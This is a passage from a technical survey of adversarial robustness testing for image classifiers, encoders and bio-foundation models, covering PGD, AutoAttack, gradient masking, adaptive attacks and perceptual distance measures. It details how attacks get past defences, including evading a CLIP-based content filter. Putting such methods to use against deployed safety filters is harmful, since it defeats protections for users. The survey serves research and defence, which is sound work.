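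To estimate how far more training could take such models, they fitted scaling laws, curves that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. The fit used eight networks of 6 to 316 million parameters, datasets of 5 to 100 million images, and generators of varying quality. For a network with $N$ parameters and $D$ training images of perfect quality, the predicted loss under attack is

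$$L(N, D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

As $N$ and $D$ grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero and the loss approaches 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their trained models, $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$, which gives an accuracy ceiling of about 90%.

That ceiling is extrapolated from much smaller amounts of computation. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, while their best model took a little over $10^{21}$. They also fitted a curve of a different form, whose remaining loss is 0.52. The same conversion puts the ceiling for that curve at 87%, so the figure is uncertain by at least a few percentage points.

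Under AutoAttack, the best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 perturbed images, marking their confidence in each label as low or high, and then labelled the clean originals. GPT-4 also labelled the perturbed images and got 44% right.

The three people averaged about 64% on the perturbed images, which Bartoldson and colleagues describe as 25% lower than on the originals. If people would also have correctly labeled all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling from the scaling laws. The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label is based on this calculation.

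A direct count gives a lower figure. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters, or one with high confidence, gave it the original label. They found 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. The rest did not clearly show any category.

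Both figures are rough. A 25% drop implies that the raters also mislabelled about 300 to 400 of the clean originals, so the attack can't account for the full 10%. But nobody examined the 7,371 perturbed images that the network classified correctly, and some of those may no longer match their labels. Three raters from a single team are also few for a result that affects how people read a whole leaderboard. The basic finding seems secure, though, because each rater's accuracy fell by at least 21% between the original images and the attacked ones.

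If it is right, 100% on this benchmark is not a sensible goal, because a model would have to answer "horse" for a picture that people now take for a dog. Near 100%, extra points would measure agreement with labels that no longer describe the images.

The models of 2024 were still well short of that. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap is about 17 points either way. The comparison favours people, because the attack optimised its perturbations against the network and nobody has optimised any against the three raters.

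Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing the invalid images from the benchmark, but each model receives its own perturbed images. An undefended network fails under changes far too faint to alter what a person sees, so its near-zero score needs no correction. A robust network fails only when the attack alters features that people also rely on. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues in which perturbations made against robust networks fooled people more easily than those made against ordinary ones. Invalid images will therefore become more common as defences improve, and a list of them drawn up from attacks on one network may not suit the next. Having people check a sample of each leading model's failures would be safer.

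### When the correct answer changes and the model's does not

A perturbation can also change the correct answer while the model keeps its old one. Tramèr and colleagues call the result an invariance adversarial example. The perturbed input $x^*$ lies within the budget, the model's answer is unchanged, so $f(x^*) = f(x)$, and people now assign it to a different category, so $O(x^*) \neq O(x)$. A benchmark that reuses the old label counts this failure as a success:

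| Correct answer after the change | Model's answer | By the old label | By people's new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Right | Right |
| Same | Different | Wrong | Wrong |
| Different | Same as before | Right | Wrong |
| Different | The new correct answer | Wrong | Right |

The last row describes the images on which Bartoldson's network and most of the raters agreed against the original label.

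To produce invariance examples automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST digit, found the closest training digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and altered the first towards the second within the perturbation limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

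Under ℓ0, 55 of the 100 automatic examples succeeded, with an average of about 26 changed pixels. Under ℓ∞ with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of its examples and the human editor on 88%.

Tramèr and colleagues tested these images on a model with certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no allowed perturbation changes the model's answer on an input. The proofs, from work by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, guaranteed at least 87% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. On the 100 automatic examples at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, as the certificates would suggest. Its label matched the human label on only 63% of them, and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proofs are correct, but they establish only that the model's answer stays the same. The benchmark assumed that the answer should stay the same under every allowed perturbation,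 when this depends on the image.

More robust models did worse on this test. On the automatically generated examples at a budget of 0.4 that had changed people's labels, an undefended network matched the new label 51% of the time. The Binary-ABS defence matched it 8% of the time, although its measured robust accuracy at the same budget was 60%. Training for robustness over too wide a range had made the models insensitive to differences that matter.

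A model trained this way can ignore the difference between a 3 and a 5 and still label ordinary digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how tidy the data is. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so few are borderline, and crude features can predict the label. For example, the number of bright pixels is a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but it is fairly predictive within MNIST, and a perturbation of 0.4 can't easily change it. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data brought the models closer to people's judgements, though those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

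A budget of 0.4 is nearly 13 times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so these results don't show that a third of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. The evidence for photographs is more scattered. Tramèr and colleagues cite an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, both of which are ImageNet categories. They also made an ImageNet example in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch. This change has an ℓ2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size over the whole picture is imperceptible, so no ℓ2 budget can exclude the pineapple and include the noise.

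The problem can be stated for each image separately. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that turns $x$ into a clear example of another category:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x + \delta) \text{ is a category other than } y\}$$

Because $\varepsilon^*(x)$ varies from image to image, a single budget for the whole test set will be too large for some images and too small for others. If the budget is above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the benchmark rewards a model for ignoring a real difference in that image, and if it is below, the benchmark leaves out larger changes that are harmless.

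### Perceptual measures in place of norms

Sharif and colleagues argued in 2018 that closeness under a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. The one-pixel shift described earlier shows that it isn't necessary. Evidence that it isn't sufficient comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who report that Sharif and colleagues reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the customary budget.

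One response is to replace the norm with a measure that follows human perception more closely. SSIM, the structural similarity index, is an older measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure in corresponding patches of two images. The developers of LPIPS, the learned measure mentioned in the previous section, adjusted it to fit human judgements. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi used it in 2020 to define the neural perceptual threat model. Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of normalised internal activations that an image $x$ produces, and the allowed set is

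$$\{x' : \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon\}$$

An attacker may change any pixel by any amount as long as the activations stay close to those for the original image. In principle, this permits a slight shift or change in lighting that a bound on the pixel norm would rule out.

The embeddings of foundation models can serve the same purpose. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, define the distance between two images as $\sqrt{1 - s}$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. They tested this and other measures on sets of three images, a reference and two alternatives, for which people had already chosen the alternative that looked more like the reference. A measure is right when it places the chosen alternative closer to the reference, so guessing scores 50%.

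They used two collections of such choices. NIGHTS consists of high-resolution synthetic pictures that differ in matters such as pose, colour and the number of objects. BAPPS consists of patches of 64 by 64 pixels from real photographs, damaged in various ways. The attack perturbed the reference image by up to 4/255 under ℓ∞ to reverse the measure's choice. The table gives the percentage of choices on which each measure agreed with people:

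| Measure | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Robust CLIP (FARE) | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA) | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |

DreamSim combines three encoders and is trained on human choices from the NIGHTS dataset. R-LPIPS is an adversarially trained version of LPIPS, and LipSim is a similarity measure with certified robustness to ℓ2 changes. FARE and TeCoA both fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on perturbed images, FARE without labels and TeCoA with them.

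The ordinary learned measures are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, like the classifiers they are supposed to help test. A perturbation of 4/255 overturned nearly every judgement made with CLIP or DreamSim. Adversarial fine-tuning made the measures much more robust. It also raised CLIP's agreement with people on clean images, although such training usually lowers a classifier's accuracy. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning suppresses features with no visible meaning.

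The BAPPS results are less encouraging. Under attack, even the best robust CLIP in the table was right only 26.8% of the time, well below chance. BAPPS is arguably closer to a perturbation benchmark than NIGHTS is, because it compares altered versions of the same picture, while many NIGHTS comparisons depend on pose or the number of objects.

If a distance measure puts two nearly identical images far apart, the benchmark leaves out harmless perturbations that it should test. Putting two very different images close together does more damage, because an attack can then replace one with the other while staying within the budget. An attack is an optimisation, so it will tend to find such images wherever they exist.

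Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues demonstrate the second error. They started from a plain grey image and changed it until its embedding matched that of a photograph. The result was a recognisable picture of the same subject with robust CLIP, but noise with ordinary CLIP, even though the noise was close to the photograph by CLIP's distance.

They also built a filter that labels an image as safe or pornographic according to its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection. With ordinary CLIP, the filter recognised 91.6% of the unsafe images before an attack and 4.2% after perturbations of up to 8/255. With the FARE version, it recognised 92.2% before and 75.0% after. The attacker knew the encoder but not the labelled collection, so a real filter built on a public encoder could be vulnerable to the same attack.

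A benchmark of encoders can also be circular. If CLIP's own distance defines the budget, the budget excludes any perturbation that moves CLIP's embedding far, and CLIP will look robust. Encoders with similar training may benefit too. A designer who uses a learned measure should take it from a model outside the comparison, test the measure itself with adversarial attacks, and have people look at some of the images it admits.

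Perceptual distances also have a theoretical limit, because finding one that always matches people's labels is at least as hard as solving the classification task. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with people's labels if every image of the same category as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any image of another category. Anyone who had such a distance could classify every image perfectly by storing one labelled example per category and choosing the nearest, which would make the classifiers under test unnecessary. Benchmarks can use a less complete measure, because they need to recognise only a safe region around each test image.

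### Biological data and the limits of instruments

Some foundation models work on data that nobody judges by eye. A protein model may read a file of coordinates for thousands of atoms, and a person looking at the file couldn't tell whether an atom had moved slightly, so "imperceptible" needs another definition. *(Be Cautious!) Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust to Biologically Plausible Perturbations* (ICML 2026) applies the word to changes that current measurement tools often can't detect. For the paper, Duan, Zhang and colleagues ran 2,128 experiments on 11 models and seven tasks.

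The case for reusing labels is in some ways stronger for molecular coordinates than for photographs. If an instrument can't distinguish two sets of coordinates, the measurement gives no reason to think one describes the molecule better than the other. A model that assigns them different functions is responding to measurement error. The perturbation budget can then come from the instrument's known precision, which is easier to defend than a convention such as 8/255.

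However, many of the changes that Duan and Zhang list are large enough to detect, including missing stretches of a protein, renamed components and damaged file headers. These often preserve the label because they change the record and not the molecule. A broken disulfide bond is harder to classify. Such bonds hold many proteins in shape, so a missing one may be a clerical error or a real difference that alters what the protein does. A biologist has to decide which, just as a person has to decide whether a perturbed image of a horse still shows a horse.

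Most of the models were fragile. GearNet, which predicts a protein's function from its structure, lost between 6% and 15% of its accuracy on an enzyme task under these perturbations. The accuracy of BLAST, a much older program that matches sequences, hardly changed. Duan and Zhang take this as a sign that foundation models are more brittle than traditional tools, but the comparison is uneven because BLAST doesn't read atomic coordinates, so noise in them can't affect it.

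GearNet was even more sensitive to how its input was prepared. It represents a protein as a network of links between nearby components, and a small change in the cutoff for "nearby" can add or remove links. In the worst case, a 1% difference in this network reduced GearNet's score from about 0.7 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Linking each component to a fixed number of neighbours was less brittle than using a cutoff distance.

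CryoDRGN was the main exception. It reconstructs the three-dimensional shape of molecules from many noisy electron-microscope images, and the quality of the reconstruction is measured by its resolution in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), where lower is better. PGD perturbations left the resolution at 3.50 at every reported severity, which Duan and Zhang attribute mainly to errors averaging out over the many images. But shifting the images sideways, which involves no search for the worst case, worsened the resolution to 7.20 at medium severity and 64.66 at the highest. CryoDRGN's stability under "worst-case" attack therefore applies only to the pixel changes that PGD searched.

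## Searching for the worst perturbation

Suppose a model misclassifies a photograph under 0.1% of the changes that a benchmark allows. Its average-case accuracy on that photograph is 99.9% and its worst-case accuracy is zero, but testers will only learn about the zero if they find one of the failures. When a share $p$ of the perturbation set causes failure, the chance that $k$ random draws include at least one failure is

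$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a randomly drawn perturbation causes a failure with probability $p = 0.001$, 100 draws find at least one failure about 9.5% of the time, and 5,000 draws find one about 99.3% of the time. Random testing would be slow but adequate for failures this common.

Adversarial failures can be far rarer. Take the linear model described earlier, with equal weights and a colour image of 150,528 numbers, and suppose 5% of the largest possible push is enough to change its answer. Someone who knows the weights can easily change the answer. If each number instead moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, the chance of reaching 5% is below $e^{-188}$, or less than one in $10^{81}$.

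An exact search is also impractical for large networks. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard even for simple networks made of ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. This means that no known method has a running time that stays manageable on every such network as it grows. Each unit is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern the network is linear, so the worst change is easy to compute. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Exact solvers can rule out many patterns without checking each one, which makes small networks feasible. For larger networks, testers rely on searches that may miss failures.

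### Projected gradient descent

Most of these searches follow the model's gradient. For each number in the image, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 150,528 rates together with a few times the computation needed to run the model once. It requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs.

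Projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step attack mentioned earlier, is the standard method. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe it as starting from a random image $x_0$ within the budget and then repeating one update. For an ℓ∞ budget, the update is

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

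Here $B$ is the set of allowed images around the original, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $L$ is usually the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The sign function keeps only the direction of each rate, so every number moves by the same amount. The projection then moves any number outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value.

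Suppose a pixel's red value is 120 on the 0 to 255 scale, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The random start might put it at 123. If its gradient stays positive, three steps take it to 125, 127 and 129, and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient later turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value moves back down. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack instead steps along the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it exceeds the budget.

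After a set number of steps, the tester checks whether the model's answer is wrong. One run can get stuck at an image where the loss is higher than at all nearby images but the answer is still right, so careful testers repeat the attack from several random starts. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating the attack can often lower the measured accuracy by 10% or more. The same procedure works on an encoder without a head if the tester replaces $L$ with how far the embedding moves.

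The step size also matters. If it is too small, the attack may run out of steps before it finds an error. If it is too large, the image jumps between the edges of the budget. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried several fixed step sizes on dozens of models and found that the best one varied across models. A researcher testing a new defence has little reason to keep looking for the setting that causes the most errors.

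### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that nobody has to choose these settings. It runs four attacks in a fixed order. Researchers still use it; for example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the same four attacks for its tests.

The first attack, Auto-PGD (APGD), is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole range of allowed perturbations. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. It then restarts from the best image found so far.

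This first attack maximises cross-entropy, which works badly on very confident models. A classifier gives each category a score and converts the scores to probabilities. With scores of 10, 7 and 4, the top category gets a probability of about 95%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every decision unchanged, but the other categories' probabilities fall to about $e^{-300}$ or less, which a computer rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient then becomes zero too, so the attack has no direction to follow.

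The second attack is APGD with a loss that avoids this problem, the difference of logits ratio. If $z_i$ is the score of category $i$, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores, the basic form is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For scores of 10, 7 and 4, this is −3/6, or −0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. AutoAttack uses a targeted version with a slightly different denominator. It targets the nine wrong categories with the highest scores on the clean image, one at a time. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, the untargeted version reduced accuracy to 48.41% and the targeted version reduced it to 35.93%.

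The third attack, targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. It treats the boundary between the correct category and a target category as locally flat and moves the image towards that boundary while keeping it close to the original. The attack succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within the budget. Like the second attack, it tries nine targets.

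The last is the black-box Square Attack. It makes up to 5,000 queries, randomly changing square patches of the image and keeping the changes that bring the model's scores closer to a misclassification. Because it uses no gradients, it can succeed on models whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

AutoAttack counts an image as a failure if any of the four attacks breaks it, so each attack needs to run only on the images that survived the previous ones. This saves a lot of computation, because an image that fails under the first attack takes at most 100 gradient steps, while one that survives all four takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

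### Upper and lower bounds

Accuracy under any of these attacks is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certificates, the proofs mentioned in the previous section, give a lower bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model that its developers had trained to be easy to certify. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. These are lower and upper bounds on the model's true robust accuracy, and they leave only 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. The developers had reported 96.38% accuracy under their own attack, so AutoAttack reduced the gap between the bounds from about 3 percentage points to 0.64.

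One way to prove that no allowed perturbation can change a model's answer is to calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit could take under any such perturbation. The proof succeeds if the correct category's lowest possible score is above every other category's highest. These ranges widen from layer to layer, and in a large ordinary network they soon become too wide to prove anything.

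Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the top answer has a probability of at least $p$, with $p$ above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

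can change the smoothed answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 1.16. Testers estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. It applies to the smoothed classifier, which must run the network many times per image, and not to the original network.

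Smoothing works on large models, but only for small perturbations. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise before a large pretrained classifier labelled the image. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over a 224-pixel image, that budget changes each colour value by about 0.33/255, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. Covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 would require a certified radius of 6.09, about 12 times as large. At the usual budgets, benchmarks of large models therefore mostly have an upper bound on worst-case accuracy but no useful lower bound.

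### What happened when published defences met AutoAttack

Without a lower bound, a score depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it, and Croce and Hein showed how weak many published attacks had been. They ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 models from recent papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST defence's accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The exception was a model whose developers had used PGD with 180 restarts, where AutoAttack's figure was only 0.03 points higher than theirs.

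A few of the reported figures were measured on only part of a test set, which could explain small differences but not the large drops. Several defences presented as the best available were less robust than Mądry's adversarially trained network from 2017.

The results for four CIFAR-10 defences show why AutoAttack needs different kinds of attack. The first is Mądry's network. The second, bilateral adversarial training, perturbs labels as well as images during training. The third replaces the usual training loss, and the fourth, k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. All figures are percentages at a budget of about 8/255, with each attack run separately on the full test set:

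| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Bilateral training | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.60 |
| Replaced loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.40 |
| k-WTA | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |

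On Mądry's network, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same accuracy. On the network with the replaced loss, APGD with cross-entropy hardly lowers the accuracy, while the targeted version makes the network misclassify every image. On k-WTA, FAB finds no errors and Square finds the most. For bilateral training, the combined accuracy is lower than under any single attack because the attacks succeed on partly different images.

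Targeted APGD was the most reliable attack across all the models. Model accuracy under it was never more than 12 points higher than under the best attack, while the largest gaps were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

### Gradient masking

Many of these overestimates come from gradient masking, in which a model still has adversarial examples but its gradients do not help an attack find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six completely and one partly. Mądry's adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attacks.

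Athalye and colleagues found three causes, each with its own remedy. Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. If the step returns an image close to its input, the attacker can run it normally but treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. For a classifier $f$ behind such a step $g$, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(x)}$$

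Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker use gradients against a defense that processes the image with a non-differentiable step. The attacker applies the step as usual on the forward pass, but computes gradients as if it left the image unchanged. These gradients are slightly wrong, but over many updates they usually lead to an adversarial example. If the step changes the image a lot, the attacker can compute gradients through a smooth approximation of it instead.

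Other defences transform the image at random, so a gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. Attackers can average the gradients over many random transformations, a method called expectation over transformation. A third group of defences runs a long chain of computations in which gradients vanish or explode. Attackers can avoid this by rewriting the problem in terms of variables whose gradients behave normally.

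Two signs of masking appeared earlier: an attack that fails even with an unlimited budget, and accuracy that doesn't fall as the budget grows. Other results also suggest masking, such as one large step working better than many small ones, random sampling finding errors that gradient attacks miss, or a black-box attack beating a white-box one. The k-WTA results in the table show the last of these, since the black-box Square attack leaves 20.44% accuracy and the white-box targeted APGD leaves 32.34%.

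None of these signs is conclusive. Square also slightly outperformed both versions of APGD on the certified MNIST model, whose robustness is not in doubt. Still, any of these signs is a reason to try other attacks before publishing a score.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tested it with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 such defences from three leading conferences and, using existing techniques, reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. A common mistake in the original papers was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

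For k-WTA, they first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as the original test, and saw the loss jump up and down instead of rising steadily. They then plotted the loss near clean images and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, so the gradient at any point described only the stretch it was on. To smooth out the jumps, they averaged gradients over 20,000 random perturbations of the image at each step. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-WTA network from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, much worse than adversarial training alone would have done.

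Another of the 13, *The Odds Are Odd*, tries to detect adversarial images by adding noise and checking whether the model's scores shift unusually. Ordinary PGD produces images with abnormally high confidence, so they are easy to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead perturbed each image until its scores matched those of a real photograph from another category. This lowered the detection rate from the claimed 71.4% to 17%. When they also averaged over the noise during the attack, the detection rate fell to zero, and the attack still fooled the classifier every time.

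A third defence, a generative classifier, used so much randomness that it misclassified even an unchanged image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the model misclassified it.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", which limits what AutoAttack can do. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Their k-WTA result supports this caution. AutoAttack left the defended network with 18.50% accuracy, and a longer run of the Square Attack with ten restarts left it with 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. The adapted attack reduced accuracy to nearly zero on a different network with the same defence. A leaderboard needs a fixed set of attacks so that scores are comparable, but showing that a new kind of defence works also requires an attack designed for that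 defence.

### Robust, or only hard to attack?

A newer group of defences tries to remove the adversarial perturbation from an image before classifying it, a method called purification. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested versions that try to do this by compressing and then reconstructing the image. In most of their experiments, they put a learned compression model in front of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

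One of these models, Hyperprior, looked much more robust than it was. It had 78.73% accuracy on clean images and 78.84% under 10-step white-box PGD at 4/255. But an attack that ignored the compression and used only the classifier's gradients lowered accuracy to 48.76%, a sign of gradient masking. When Räber and colleagues trained another network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradients in the attack, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

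Replacing the gradients that passed through Hyperprior with random numbers confirmed the masking. After 400 steps at 16/255, accuracy was 76.58% with the random numbers and 77.84% with the real gradients, so the real gradients were no more useful to the attack than random numbers.

Other compression models were more robust, particularly those designed to produce realistic reconstructions. Compression discards fine detail, such as the exact texture of leaves, and these models generate plausible detail to replace it. One model, CRDR, has an adjustable level of realism, so Räber and colleagues could compare high and low settings of the same system.

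With high realism at 4/255, accuracy fell from 36.10% after 10 attack steps to 23.30% after 50, 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. A tester who stopped at 10 steps would have reported nearly twice the accuracy found at 400. High realism still had an advantage at 400 steps, where accuracy with low realism was 7.68%. Part of the difference comes from higher clean accuracy (62.02% against 46.14%), but the high setting also kept a larger share of its correct answers (31% against 17%).

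Räber and colleagues argue that masking does not cause this advantage. At 4/255, attacks using CRDR's real gradients did more damage than attacks using those of an imitation network, the opposite of the Hyperprior result. At 16/255, a 400-step attack reduced accuracy to 1.30%, so the search could find failures when the budget allowed them. They also measured how jagged the loss was around attacked images by its standard deviation, which was 0.334 with low realism and 0.316 with high realism, so greater realism did not make the loss harder to follow.

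These tests make it unlikely that high realism works the way Hyperprior did. But the undefended classifier's figure was only 0.054, so both CRDR settings make the loss much more irregular. At 16/255, the imitation network sometimes gave the stronger attack, which also suggests some masking. The remaining 19.22% is the accuracy under current attacks, and better attacks may lower it. Putting CRDR in front of 11 top RobustBench models, which were already robust, lowered the accuracy of every one.

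Slow defences can also hide failures, because an attack has to run the defence many times per image and few researchers can test it thoroughly. One purification method based on diffusion models takes more than an hour to process 100 images, while CRDR takes 1.5 seconds. In a small trial, Räber and colleagues reduced the diffusion method's accuracy to around 20% at 8/255.

### Judging robustness from the gradients

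A thorough search is slow and can still fail, so some researchers have looked for ways to estimate robustness without attacking the model. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposal on the observation that the gradients of robust image models tend to follow the shapes in a picture, while those of fragile models look more scattered.

Their method, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), computes one gradient per image, using the model's own answer as the label. It keeps only the signs of the gradient and turns them into a greyscale picture. It then finds the strongest edges in that picture and in the original image, and measures how well the two sets of edges match. One of its measures is the Dice score, which for edge sets $A$ and $B$ is

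$$\text{Dice}(A, B) = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The score is 1 if the edges coincide and 0 if they never overlap. SGA averages the results over about ten images, which need no labels and can be unrelated to the model's task. Wang and colleagues used celebrity portraits and photographs of places.

A test of SGA on 38 models in four groups measured how often it ranked a pair of models in the same order as a 50-step PGD attack. The rankings matched for 83.72% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This was 9.38 percentage points higher than the best earlier method tested. Randomly rearranging the gradient's values across the image lowered agreement to 62.08%, so the positions of those values carry information about robustness. SGA scored 14 classifiers in about 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to test one of them on 1,000 images.

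The agreement was about 96% for classifiers tested under ℓ2 and 87% for those tested under ℓ∞, but 78% for CLIP-type models and 73% for five versions of LLaVA. Five models make only ten pairs, so the LLaVA figure is weak evidence. In the CLIP group, the model that was most robust under PGD usually ranked fifth out of seven under SGA.

SGA also has 4,608 possible settings for filtering, smoothing and comparing the edges. The 83.72% agreement comes from choosing the settings that spread the models' scores most widely, without looking at the attack results. Choosing the settings using the attack results raises agreement to 97.82%, which mainly shows how much the choice of settings matters.

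Gradient masking could mislead SGA, since the gradient is the only thing it measures about the model. The simplest kind of masking, multiplying the model's scores by a constant, may do little harm, because it can shrink the gradient without changing its signs, and some of SGA's settings ignore the gradient's size. If the gradient becomes exactly zero, however, there are no edges to compare. A defence like Hyperprior, whose gradients are no more useful to an attacker than noise, would probably get a low score, which would be correct.

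The more serious risk is a fragile model with neat-looking gradients. A developer could train a model so that its gradients trace the edges of objects, or add a processing step that produces such gradients, without removing the adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues point out that influencing the score requires changing the model's sensitivity to its input, and they suggest that better alignment may itself improve robustness. This is possible, but the experiments offer little evidence on deliberate masking, because every model except a standard ResNet-50 and the original CLIP encoder had an adversarially trained image component, and none used k-WTA or purification.

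Wang and colleagues recommend using SGA to screen models before running full attacks, which seems reasonable. It can help a tester decide which of several hundred versions of a model to examine first. SGA gives only a score for comparing similar models, not a robust accuracy, and an attack could still find a perturbation that makes a high-scoring model fail.

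## Measuring how far an embedding moves

The attacks described so far try to cause a wrong answer, but an encoder without a head outputs only an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Testers can still compare a photograph's embedding with those of edited copies. If mild JPEG compression moves the embedding a long way, any program that uses it may behave differently. The comparison needs no labels, so testers can use any collection of images and test an encoder before anyone has chosen a task for it. The same approach works for text encoders, with reworded sentences in place of edited pictures.

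### Three measures of spread

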